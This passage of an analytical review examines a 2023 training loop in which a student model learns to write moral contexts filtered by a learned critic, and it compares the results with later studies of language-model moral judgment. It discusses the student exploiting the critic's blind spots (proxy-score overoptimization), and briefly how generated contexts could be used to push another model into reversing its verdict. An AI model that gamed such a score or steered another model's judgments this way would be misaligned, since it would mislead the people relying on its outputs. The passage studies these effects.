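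The moral loop asks for contexts in both directions. The direction is part of the input, so the student learns a separate set of probabilities for each one, and the loop doesn't alternate between conflicting rewards. Within a direction, there is only one critic. It was trained on majority votes, so if raters disagreed about a context, the minority's view didn't count.

To apply the idea, researchers could train two critics on ratings from groups of people with different moral views and alternate between them. However, the critics would probably agree about many contexts, such as setting a fire at a barbecue, which violates the assumption that the two groups have separate favorites. Suppose that a third of the student's contexts pass both critics, a third pass only the first and a third pass only the second. If each critic makes half of the selections and the student learns perfectly, the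 share of contexts that pass both grows to 50 percent after one round, 67 percent after two and 80 percent after three.

Alternating between pass-or-fail critics would gradually remove the contexts that people disagree about. Training a separate student with each critic would avoid this, because a context would need to pass only one critic to survive.

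## How good the resulting contexts are

Rao and colleagues set aside 6,000 actions from Social-Chem-101 to evaluate the students. For each action and direction, every student generated one context by greedy decoding and ten by nucleus sampling. The critic scored these contexts, and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated a subset of unreported size. The test actions come from the same collection as the training actions, so the results are evidence only about everyday conduct of that kind.

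Three workers rated whether each context caused a significant shift, a slight one or none. A context counts as valid if the shift is significant or slight. All three workers gave the same answer 57 percent of the time, and at least two did so 82 percent of the time. In the other 18 percent, all three must have answered differently, leaving no majority. If the researchers merged "significantly" and "slightly" before counting votes, those contexts would count as valid by two to one, but the researchers don't explain how they handled them. On grammar and rationales, all three workers agreed over 90 percent of the time.

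### Critic scores and human ratings

The table compares the two kinds of rating for the single greedy context.

| Writer | Passed by the critic | Average critic score | Valid according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53% | 0.69 | 56% |
| First student | 68% | 0.75 | 54% |
| Round one | 75% | 0.80 | 60% |
| Round two | 79% | 0.83 | 62% |
| Final student | 86% | 0.88 | 71% |

From GPT-3 to the final student, the share of contexts that pass the critic rises by 33 percentage points, and the share that human raters judge valid rises by 15. The human gain is large enough to trust, since about 80 rated contexts per model would be enough to distinguish it from chance if the samples were separate and random.

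Nearly all of the disagreement between the critic and people arises from GPT-3 to the first student, where the pass rate rises by 15 points but human validity falls by 2. From the first student to the final one, the pass rate rises by 18 points and human validity by 17. The number of valid contexts among the ten sampled also rises similarly, by 2.0 according to the critic and 1.9 according to people. Human ratings therefore confirm most of the improvement among the students, although the critic overrates all of them.

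A critic with constant error rates could not produce a 33-point gain from a 15-point one. Let v be the share of contexts that are valid, t the share of valid contexts that the critic passes, and f the share of invalid contexts that it passes. Then

pass rate = v × t + (1 − v) × f.

If t and f stay the same, a 15-point rise in v raises the pass rate by 15 × (t − f) points, which is at most 15. At least 18 of the 33 points must therefore come from changes in the critic's error rates.

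The critic also passes contexts that people reject, so the explanation can't only be that it passes more of the valid ones, which would be harmless. Of every 100 contexts from the final student, the critic passes 86 and people accept 71. Even if the 86 include all 71, the other 15 must come from the 29 that people reject, so the critic passes at least 15 of those 29, or just over half. For the first student, the minimum is 14 of 46, or 30 percent. These minimums assume that the contexts people rated were typical of the whole test set.

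### Why a score used for selection overstates progress

Suppose that GPT-3 writes 100 contexts, of which 56 are valid, and that the critic passes 48 of the valid ones and 5 of the others. GPT-3's pass rate is then 53 percent, close to its true validity of 56 percent. If a student learns to write only contexts like the 53 that passed, its pass rate will be 100 percent, but only 48 in 53 of its contexts, or 91 percent, will be valid. The pass rate rises by 47 points and validity by only 35, because the student has also learned to write the kinds of invalid context that the critic fails to detect.

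A related effect is the *winner's curse*. The option that scores best on a noisy test has probably been lucky, so its score overstates its quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small set of test items. The final instructions' score on that set exceeded their accuracy on 600 other items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, but by only 1 to 5 points when it had 256, because luck affects scores less on larger sets.

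The problem with the moral critic is bias, which more test items would not correct. If the critic overrates contexts that mention a person in need, it will overrate them for new actions too. With 6,000 actions, chance should already move its pass rate by less than a percentage point in either direction.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example with no noise. A model that accurately fits past data recommends a treatment and predicts a result comparable to the best achievable, but the actual result is zero. Holding back data for evaluation doesn't prevent this, because the model is much less accurate for the recommended treatment than it is on average.

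The moral critic wasn't trained on the students' writing, which may explain much of the early gap between pass rate and human validity. The student that Rao and colleagues trained without the critic's filtering had a higher pass rate than GPT-3 but lower human validity, and selection by the critic can't have caused that. The pass rate was 3 points below human validity for GPT-3, 9 points above it for the unfiltered student and 14 points above it for the filtered one. The critic's error therefore changed by 17 points between GPT-3 and the filtered student, and about 12 of those points appeared without any filtering.

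Human validity was still rising at the last stage of the moral loop, so the critic's scores exaggerate the students' quality but don't hide a decline. Such a decline would suggest *overoptimization*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising a substitute score lowers true quality. The paper describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" model stood in for human raters. As training took the model further from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then declined.

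### How strong the shifts are

If S is the share of contexts with a significant effect and L the share with a slight effect, then validity is V = S + L and the defeasibility score is D = S + L/2. Solving for the two shares gives

S = 2D − V and L = 2(V − D).

The published scores therefore show how strong each writer's shifts were. Because the scores are rounded, the percentages below could be off by up to two points. The last column includes contexts with the opposite effect.

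| Writer | Validity | Defeasibility | Significant | Slight | No shift as requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 18% | 38% | 44% |
| First student | 0.54 | 0.42 | 30% | 24% | 46% |
| Round one | 0.60 | 0.48 | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| Round two | 0.62 | 0.50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Final student | 0.71 | 0.56 | 41% | 30% | 29% |

The final student produces significant shifts more than twice as often as GPT-3. The combined score does not show how often shifts are significant. A student whose contexts all produced slight shifts would score 0.50, the same as the round-two student, which fails on 38 percent of its attempts and produces significant shifts on another 38 percent.

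The breakdown suggests another reason for the early gain measured by the critic. The first student was no more likely than GPT-3 to write a valid context, but its valid contexts were stronger. The critic learned from votes on whether a context had the requested effect at all, and workers probably disagreed more often about slight effects, so strong contexts may get higher scores. From GPT-3 to the final student, validity rose by 15 points and the share of significant shifts rose by 23, which is closer to the 33-point gain measured by the critic. Some of the apparent inflation may therefore be a real increase in strength, but not all of it can be, since the critic also passes many of the final student's contexts that people reject.

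### The comparison with GPT-4

Rao and colleagues report that their student outperformed much larger models. On 1,000 test examples, the critic passed 86 percent of the final student's contexts, 77 percent of GPT-4's, 71 percent of GPT-3.5's and 39 percent of those from Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model. People did not evaluate the contexts from the other three models.

That makes the student's win over GPT-4 doubtful. The critic had selected the student's training data, and its pass rate for the student's contexts was 15 points higher than the rate at which people judged them valid. For GPT-3, its pass rate was 3 points lower than people's. If the critic also underrated GPT-4 by 3 points, people would have accepted about 80 percent of GPT-4's contexts, compared with 71 percent of the student's. This is only a guess, because the critic may have overrated GPT-4 too, but the student's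 nine-point lead in the critic's pass rate is too small to settle which model was better.

The conditions were also unequal. The student had trained on hundreds of thousands of selected examples, while GPT-4 got the short prompt that the researchers had chosen for GPT-3, with no examples. A fairer test would also have generated several contexts with GPT-4 and used the one that the critic scored highest.

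The human ratings support the claim that the student surpassed its much larger teacher, GPT-3. The larger models in the comparison have all long been superseded, so the comparison doesn't show how the student would perform against a current large model.

### The released dataset

The δ-Rules-of-Thumb dataset has about five contexts per action. Rao and colleagues put its size at 1.2 million entries because they count its 578,000 contexts and their rationales separately.

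In a sample of 1,000, people judged 85.9 percent of the contexts and 98.5 percent of the rationales valid. The margin of error for the contexts is about two points. About 68 percent of the sampled contexts had a significant effect, 18 percent had a slight one, and 14 percent failed. At that rate, roughly 81,000 contexts in the full dataset would fail.

Rao and colleagues describe this quality as on par with human-written datasets. They cite West and colleagues, whose statements were about everyday causes and effects. The relevant comparison would have been with human-written contexts for the same actions, but Rao and colleagues didn't ask people to write any.

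The contexts in the dataset are much better than what any of the students writes unaided. The round-two student supplied contexts for the largest group of actions. People accept about 63 percent of its sampled contexts, or 1.7 valid contexts for every invalid one, compared with 6.1 in the dataset. If all the contexts had come from this student, the filter would have had to pass valid ones at about 3.6 times the rate of invalid ones. Even a filter that makes many errors can improve the data this much if it can discard most of what it receives.

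People accept only 73 percent of the contexts sampled from the final student, even though it was trained on the dataset, partly because it has to answer every request. The dataset's 85.9 percent covers only actions for which the loop found at least one high-scoring context, while the student's results include harder actions. Getting contexts of the dataset's quality for new actions would require running the critic on the student's output too.

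The dataset has 312,000 contexts that should lower acceptability and 266,000 that should raise it. The loop requested equal numbers, so the filters must have removed more of those meant to raise it. Rao and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be easier to make an everyday action worse, since almost anything becomes less acceptable if it hurts someone, while an already kind action has less room to improve. People also accepted slightly more of the contexts that lower acceptability (87.6 percent compared with 84.2), but in a sample of this size the difference could be due to chance. A model trained on the whole dataset would see 17 percent more contexts that lower acceptability than contexts that raise it, unless its developers balanced the two.

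### Shifts and changes of verdict

These ratings don't show whether a context reversed a judgment, because nobody asked the workers for a verdict before and after reading it. The published figures give a rough upper limit at best. Only contexts that push against a clear default judgment can overturn it, which rules out about half of the dataset. About 68 percent of contexts produce a significant shift, so if overturning also requires one, at most about a third of the dataset overturns a judgment, and the true share could be much lower.

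Measuring how often the contexts overturn a moral judgment would take two more questions per context, one about the action alone and one about the action in context. The answers could be verdicts like those Morlat and colleagues collected, which can show when a change of circumstances turns blame into support. In their study, 101 people chose between blame, neutrality and support for 300 scenarios, with 50 versions of each of six actions. The researchers chose actions whose moral status depends heavily on context, so the share of changed verdicts would probably be lower for ordinary actions.

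### Later work

No one seems to have independently audited δ-Rules-of-Thumb, trained a later model on it, or repeated the 2023 test with current models.

In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 collections, including this dataset. They examined where the data came from but didn't re-rate individual contexts. They found that 27 collections are linked by borrowing and that most collections trace back to three sources, including Social-Chem-101. All three rely mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers, so agreement between the collections built on them is weaker evidence than it appears.

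The survey also warns that evaluating language models with text that language models wrote is circular, especially when the aim is to describe human judgment. A model tested on δ-Rules-of-Thumb could do well partly because it shares GPT-3's assumptions. Clausen and colleagues prefer "agreement" to "accuracy" for comparisons with human moral judgments, and the validity figures are also best read as agreement with a small group of paid raters.

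The closest test of a newer model comes from *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether models defer too much to users' opinions. For this study, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 write a scenario of at most one sentence that would make an action more likely to be moral. For example, if Anna skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away, the scenario might be that Anna is supporting three children and can't take more days off work. Two of the researchers' colleagues judged 92 percent of such scenarios to be high quality.

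That figure isn't comparable with the 2023 results. The two raters examined only 100 examples in total, some from a different task, and GPT-5 received a situation, a social norm and the person's intention along with the action. Still, the figure suggests that a newer model can write good contexts from a simple prompt, without a critic or repeated training. If so, the main advantage of a small specialized student today would be its lower cost.

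Atwell and colleagues also asked six other models how probable it was that an action was moral, with and without the added scenario. The answers were not very consistent. Across this and two other tasks, the models' revised probabilities typically differed by about 30 percentage points from what their other answers implied under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Counting how often the answer crosses 50 percent would be an easy way to look for overturned verdicts, but this inconsistency makes it less reliable.

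There also appear to be no tests of whether training on generated contexts improves a model's moral judgment. In related work, *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to write rules of thumb and predict moral judgments. The models did better when training included extra information, such as which broad moral concern was at stake, but this information did not consist of contexts that change the judgment. Sauter and Schirmer measured how 22 models respond to added contexts but did not train any of them on such contexts.

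*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) tested Delphi, a model trained on human moral judgments, on 259 actions to which researchers had added contexts of varying complexity by hand. Delphi beat GPT-3 by 16.1 percent in accuracy. A similar test could measure whether generated contexts improve a model. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same human judgments, train one further on δ-Rules-of-Thumb and the other on an equal amount of unrelated text, and compare them on contexts that people wrote. The test set should include irrelevant contexts as well as decisive ones, because a model trained only on contexts that are supposed to matter might learn to change its verdict whenever someone adds a detail.

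## What gets past the filters

Rao and colleagues read outputs from the final student and describe three kinds of error in the contexts. They give one example of each but don't report how common each kind is.

| Error | Action | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Staying up all night | While in a relationship |
| Implausible | Participating in a chess team | The team is made up of people convicted of a serious crime |
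| Opposite effect | Offering people money | The person is in a vulnerable financial situation (meant to make the offer less acceptable) |

The final student learned from filtered contexts, but neither filter checks what it writes afterward. The examples therefore show mistakes the student still makes, and the critic might have rejected some of them. But bad contexts do get past the filters, since people rejected 14 percent of a sample from the released dataset. The paper labels all of these "invalid", so it is unclear how many had no effect and how many had the opposite effect. The 14 percent may not include implausible contexts, because raters judged only a context's effect.

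### Which filter should have caught each error

Rao and colleagues call a context trivial if it adds a detail that often matters morally for other actions but not for the one being judged. Being in a relationship matters for flirting with a coworker, but hardly for staying up all night. The critic should reject such contexts, since raters had marked similar ones "Neutral" in its training data. It could fail if it has learned which details usually matter but doesn't check whether they matter for the given action. Relationships are a common subject in the dataset. In a sample of 10,000 contexts, the topic-modelling program put 116 under "committed", 99 under "relationship" and 55 under "married". The redundancy filter can't identify trivial contexts, because it compares contexts only with each other.

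Neither filter checks for implausible contexts. The redundancy filter may favor them, since a bizarre context is unlikely to repeat an earlier one. The critic could still have flagged the chess example because its effect is unclear. Some people might avoid a team of convicted criminals, but a chess team in a prison could do a lot of good.

The critic is also supposed to catch opposite effects, and its input includes the requested direction. But the word "vulnerable" may have misled the student, and it could mislead the critic in the same way. Vulnerability is a common topic in the dataset, and it makes many actions worse. Giving money is an exception, because help is worth more to a person who needs it. Still, the example isn't a clear error, because someone deep in debt is also easier to exploit with an offer of money, such as payment for a kidney. The context could make the offer better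 or worse depending on what the money is for, which the action doesn't specify.

Using the critic to score every context twice, once for each direction, would take little compute and could reveal some of these failures. A context with a real effect should score high in one direction and low in the other, and a trivial one should score low in both. If a context scores high in both directions, the scores probably reflect its subject rather than its effect. Rao and colleagues don't report trying this.

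People can also check for relevance and plausibility directly. *MoReBench* (2025) grades models' moral reasoning against criteria written for each case. Under its guidelines, a good answer doesn't highlight morally irrelevant factors or make unwarranted assumptions, and it identifies facts that would change the conclusion. A ban on irrelevant factors would catch the relationship, and one on unwarranted assumptions might catch the criminal chess team. But writing case-specific criteria for 115,000 actions would be very expensive.

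### Details that shouldn't matter

The critic is a language model, so it could share other models' difficulties in telling relevant details from irrelevant ones. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on 12 short moral cases from earlier research. Based on the judgments of 590 raters, four of the models were significantly better than people at identifying the morally important features, and none was significantly worse. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases in which irrelevant details surrounded the important ones, and several models did significantly worse than people on these.

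In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues tested whether irrelevant material also changes models' verdicts. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, split equally between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. The stories describe things like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse a person from their usual duties. They added a story or picture to each moral question. They tested the stories on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and on the larger GPT-4.1.

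Some of the effects were large. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories reduced Llama 3.2's chance of choosing the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. On a set of everyday situations, they made Gemma 3 more likely to call the behavior wrong, by 48 points.

The neutral stories suggest that these two results have different causes. In the clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right choice by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so at least 21 points of Llama's 30-point drop came from adding any story at all. Neutral stories made Gemma slightly less likely to call behavior wrong, so its 48-point shift came from the unpleasantness.

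Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to them. When Qwen3 generated written reasoning before answering, the reasoning included speculation that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the person in a bad mood. The model was partly predicting what the person would do instead of judging what they should do. Effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to larger models.

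Smaller edits have smaller effects. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant sentence. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changed their verdicts in 7.5 percent of cases. The researchers consider this largely noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 percent of the unedited dilemmas.

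That comparison makes the models look more stable than they are. The noise figure includes any dilemma on which at least one of three runs disagreed, while the edited version had only one chance to differ from the majority verdict. If a model's answers vary between two verdicts, the comparable noise is between a third and two thirds of the published figure. For GPT-4.1, that would be at most 2.6 percent, but trivial edits changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts. So trivial edits do seem to have a small effect.

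Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts. If the moral critic is similarly sensitive to wording, a context could pass or fail because of how the student phrased it.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to situations from Social-Chem-101, the source of the 2023 actions. For example, someone buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting a dog from a shelter might feel joy or remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 points with positive emotions and fell by only 0.24 with negative ones.

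The researchers also used groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. With a negative emotion added, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims higher on average than the reasonable ones in 20 percent of the groups. GPT-5.1 did so in only 3 or 4 percent, whether the added emotion was positive or negative.

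Four people rated 100 of the Social-Chem-101 situations for comparison. Their average rating rose by 0.20 points with positive emotions and by 0.25 with negative ones, and only one of the four followed the models' usual pattern. Four raters are too few to show how people in general respond.

The added emotions were sometimes relevant to the moral judgment. One template, "Out of [emotion]", gives a motive, and acting out of compassion is morally different from acting out of disgust. Some of the models' shifts in judgment may therefore have been reasonable.

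Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without added noise. The noise included the stories that Shaw and colleagues had used, and details that might matter morally in other cases but not in the one given. Details of the second kind are almost exactly what Rao and colleagues mean by a trivial context. The noise often changed how many features the models listed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning.

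This is encouraging, but the similarity scores come from embeddings, which might barely change if a model added one trivial feature to a list of good ones. A model could also list the right features and still give them the wrong weight in its verdict.

### Details that should matter

A good judge also has to respond to relevant context. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models their dilemmas with and without the contexts that favor breaking a moral rule. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule with the context, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, they responded most to contexts about benefits, then suffering, and least to those about relatives and friends. The people in the survey showed the reverse order.

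A model that agrees with people about the original dilemmas doesn't necessarily respond to context as they do. GPT-4o mini matched people's choices in 65 percent of the original dilemmas, and the older OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B in only 35 percent. Yet when the added contexts were about benefits or suffering, OpenHermes followed the shifts in people's judgments more closely than GPT-4o mini did. These comparisons cover only 20 dilemmas, so the difference could be due to chance.

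Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they didn't test irrelevant changes. Neutral stories affected Llama 3.2, so some of the shifts may have come simply from adding text. But if the order of the effects is right, using a general-purpose model as the critic could favor contexts about consequences over those about personal relationships.

### Would human ratings protect the critic?

This evidence may not apply to the critic, because the studies tested general-purpose models, while Rao and colleagues trained this one on human ratings for this specific task. About a quarter of the 20,000 rated contexts were invalid. They included some that GPT-3 had written to change a judgment but that people found irrelevant, and a critic needs such examples to learn what is trivial.

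Delphi, which learned from human moral judgments, provides some support for the reply. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi disapproved of mowing the lawn at night but accepted it "if you live in the middle of nowhere", while GPT-3 disapproved in both cases. Human judgments can therefore teach a model to use relevant context, though this example doesn't show that the model would also ignore irrelevant context.

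Even with correct labels, a critic can learn shortcuts that largely ignore the action. It could then give "while in a relationship" about the same score whatever the person is doing.

Nobody seems to have checked whether the critic gives trivial contexts lower scores. Researchers could test this by moving "while in a relationship" from "going on a date with a coworker" to "staying up all night" and seeing whether the score falls. People would have to confirm that the new combinations are trivial. Rao and colleagues released the human ratings, so the test wouldn't require collecting the training data again.

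### Where raters disagree

The three raters all agreed on a context's effect only 57 percent of the time. Rao and colleagues expected this because the question is subjective, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. They are confident in the labels because at least two raters usually agreed. But a vote only identifies the most common answer, and the minority may have a good reason for disagreeing.

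Three-way splits are surprisingly common, at 18 percent of all cases. If raters choose independently among three answers, at most a quarter of the non-unanimous cases should be three-way splits, however likely each answer is. Here the share is 18 out of 43, or about 42 percent. The form may therefore have offered more answers than the "significant", "slight" and "invalid" that the paper describes, perhaps including one for opposite effects. Without the individual votes, we can't tell how often raters disagreed about the strength of an effect and how often about its direction.

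Suppose the action is "reporting a coworker for stealing" and the context is that the coworker is a close friend. Some people would find the report worse because it is disloyal, and others would find it more admirable because it is harder to do. A majority vote doesn't distinguish this case from one in which everyone agrees on the direction but one person finds the effect negligible.

Majority labels also make agreement look stronger than it is. If 80 percent of people would accept a context, a majority of three random raters will accept it about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A critic trained on these votes predicts the majority's answer, so a high score doesn't mean nearly everyone would agree. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that some groups disagree about whether a context makes an action better or worse, but the critic's single score can't identify the contexts they disagree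 about.

Morlat and colleagues avoid this loss of information by grouping scenarios by the whole distribution of human judgments. A scenario that 55 percent of people condemn can then belong to a different moral context from one that 95 percent condemn, even though a majority condemns both.

Language models' judgments differ most from people's in these divided cases. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, with an average of 32 human judgments each. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts to make the tested models less likely to recognize them from their training data. They then asked ten models for as many judgments per dilemma as people had given, and compared the shares of human and model judgments that found the behavior acceptable.

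The models' judgments were close to people's when people largely agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the models' split differed from theirs by about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a panel that combined several models. A model that always gave the same answer would differ by 50 points from people split 50–50, so the models were often much more one-sided than people. They also relied on fewer values. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, care and well-being, made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common.

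Russo and colleagues partly corrected this one-sidedness by sampling sets of values that people often mention in dilemmas on the same topic and telling the models to judge by them. This reduced the average difference from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas.

The moral critic could be one-sided for a different reason, since it was trained on labels that had already reduced three opinions to one. Its published accuracy can't show whether it is one-sided, because it was tested only on unanimous cases.

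### Cultural bias

To look for cultural bias, Rao and colleagues asked the final student model for contexts that would make "Not having freedom of speech in {country}" less acceptable, with each of eight countries filled in.

| Country | Context (lightly shortened) |
|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Japan | In a workplace setting |
| Thailand, Korea, Russia | A country with a history of human rights abuses |
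| China | The government is using its power to oppress citizens |
| India | People are expressing their opinions on controversial topics |

The paper concludes that the student may have a Western-centric bias, probably inherited from GPT-3. The contexts suggest a double standard. The student describes Thailand, Korea and Russia by their human rights records, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have histories of abuses too. It also says "Korea" without distinguishing North from South, although freedom of speech differs greatly between the two.

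Countries do differ in how they treat speech, so different answers aren't necessarily biased. "In a workplace setting" may also be an opposite-effect error, since many people accept limits on speech at work that they would reject from a government. The student may have written a poor context for three of the countries.

One action and eight countries aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. A better test would use many everyday actions, such as kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting, and have people from each country rate the contexts.

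Neither filter would remove a cultural stereotype if the raters who trained the critic shared it. Rao and colleagues don't describe those raters' backgrounds, which is a common gap in the field. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that Delphi's training data came from five crowdsourced collections, including Social-Chem-101. For some of these collections, the only thing known about the raters is that they worked on Mechanical Turk.

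Rao and colleagues tried to represent more perspectives by avoiding absolute verdicts and making the contexts diverse. But they acknowledge that deciding whether a context makes an action better or worse is also a moral judgment. The redundancy filter only makes contexts differ in their facts, so ten different contexts can all reflect the same culture's view of an action.

### What the toxicity check measures

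Rao and colleagues ran 40,000 entries from the dataset through the Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.09 and the highest was 0.83. They read the high-scoring entries and found that the offensive part was nearly always the original action, such as swearing at someone.

The low average is good evidence that most entries aren't abusive in tone, but it is weaker evidence about the exceptions. With an average of 0.09, up to 18 percent of entries could score 0.5 or more. Rao and colleagues don't report the true share, which is probably much lower.

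A polite text can also be morally wrong. One of the paper's examples with a high toxicity score is "touching your friend's butt", which the context makes less acceptable because the friend is "in the middle of a private conversation". The tool presumably reacted to the wording of the action. The more serious problem is that the context treats the touching as an interruption and ignores whether the friend consented. A toxicity score can't detect that kind of error, or a courteous excuse for hurting someone.

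The score also cannot rule out bias. Rao and colleagues expected their filters to have removed most biased entries, but the critic learned to judge whether a context has the requested effect. If raters accepted a prejudiced context, the critic would learn to accept similar ones. The topic-modelling program put 93 of 10,000 sampled contexts under "race". Reading those 93 would check for prejudice more directly than averaging the scores of 40,000 entries.

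### Acts that no context could justify

Rao and colleagues left acts such as genocide out of their study, but the student model accepts any text as an action and has no mechanism for refusing requests. If someone asks it for a context that makes genocide more ethical, it will presumably write one, along with a rationale. The paper doesn't report testing this.

One difficulty is that "more ethical" can mean two things. A *justification* makes an act right, or at least permissible. An *excuse* leaves the act wrong but makes the person less to blame, for example because someone threatened to kill them for refusing. Even the worst acts can have partial excuses. Raters had no separate option for marking excuses, so the critic may have learned to treat an excuse as if it made the act itself better. This hardly matters when the act is being late to dinner, but when it is an atrocity, the output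 could read as a defense of the act.

The rationales could make a bad context more persuasive. In the sample from the released dataset, people judged 98.5 percent of the rationales valid, compared with 85.9 percent of the contexts. If they rated every rationale, they rejected the context but accepted its rationale in at least 12.6 percent of the sampled entries. The share could be lower, because they may have rated rationales only for valid contexts, as the form for the critic's training data required.

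Newer models are also good at defending their moral verdicts. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tested models with critical questions about their own reasoning, and all of them gave relevant, fairly high-quality answers. But the paper also cites a study in which the same models failed tests of their verdicts' coherence, and it concludes that a model can defend a verdict without being able to keep it stable. By the same reasoning, a fluent rationale from the moral student is weak evidence that the context improves the action.

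Someone could also use the student to find excuses for a decision they have already made, or to change another model's verdict. Nearly all the models Sauter and Schirmer tested became more willing to break a rule when a context favored doing so. If each context independently had a 10 percent chance of reversing a model's verdict, at least one of ten would succeed about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the student can write ten with very little compute.

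Rao and colleagues say that people should never use their dataset or models for direct moral advice, and they planned to release them only to researchers who sign an agreement. These conditions may limit misuse, but they don't train the student to decline. That would require training examples in which the right answer is "none". The loop already produces candidates, which are the actions for which the critic rejects every context. Many of those actions probably do have good contexts that the student didn't find or that scored just below the threshold, so people would have to decide which ones have none.

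## Other ways to decide which outputs to keep

The critic in Rao and colleagues' 2023 loop needed 20,000 rated contexts, and it can't detect a fault that nobody asked the raters about. Other researchers have used different signals to select or reward moral text. Some of these signals need fewer new human ratings, and some keep information that is lost in a majority vote. Nobody seems to have tested them on contexts like Rao and colleagues', so how well they would work can only be inferred.

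### Rewarding questions that divide the verdict

Pyatkin and colleagues trained ClarifyDelphi to ask questions whose answers could change the verdict. If someone offers a person a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a good question, because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler. "When did you offer it?" is a poor one. Each question that the model writes during training goes through four steps:

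1. A second model imagines two answers, one that should support the default judgment and one that should weaken it.
2. An entailment model discards answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
3. Another model merges the situation, the question and each answer into one description, such as "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
4. Delphi gives each description a probability of being bad, ok or good.

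The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Delphi's probabilities for the weakening answer, W, and for the supporting answer, S:

reward = ½ × KL(W, M) + ½ × KL(S, M),

where M is the average of W and S, and KL(W, M) is the sum of W × log(W/M) over the three verdicts. The reward is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and grows as they move apart. Suppose that Delphi gives "bad", "ok" and "good" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the toddler, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the colleague. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.31, out of a possible 0.69. If the answers are "in the morning" and "in the afternoon", and the probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 for one and 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 for the other, the reward is only 0.008.

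Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring questions more likely. This stage needs no new human ratings, but it relies on the older ratings used to train Delphi, and the model that generates hypothetical answers was trained on Rudinger and colleagues' data.

A validity filter looks at one context at a time. The divergence reward compares two answers with each other, which has different consequences:

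- Two answers that each shift the verdict slightly, as intended, would pass a validity filter but earn little reward.
- If the "weakening" answer actually supports the judgment and the "supporting" answer weakens it, a validity filter would reject both. The reward stays the same, because the formula is symmetric.
- The formula ignores the order of the verdicts. Moving from mostly "ok" to mostly "good" earns as much as moving from mostly "bad" to mostly "good", so a high reward doesn't always mean that a verdict changed sides.

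The reward also doesn't penalize far-fetched answers. For example, "It was poisoned" would make offering coffee look terrible, and it would pass the entailment check because it neither contradicts the situation nor repeats it.

To evaluate the questions, Pyatkin and colleagues gave crowdworkers 500 situations. After excluding irrelevant and uninformative questions, they asked workers to judge each situation and say whether they could think of an answer to the question that would support their verdict and one that would flip it. For ClarifyDelphi's questions, workers could think of a supporting answer 73 percent of the time and a flipping answer 47 percent of the time. The table shows how often they could think of both, and how often the imagined answers changed Delphi's verdict.

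| System | People could think of both answers | Delphi's verdict flipped | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44% | 25% | 0.191 |
| Always asks "why" | 37% | 22% | 0.159 |
| Picks the question with the highest divergence | 35% | 33% | 0.259 |
| Fine-tuned without the reward | 34% | 21% | 0.144 |

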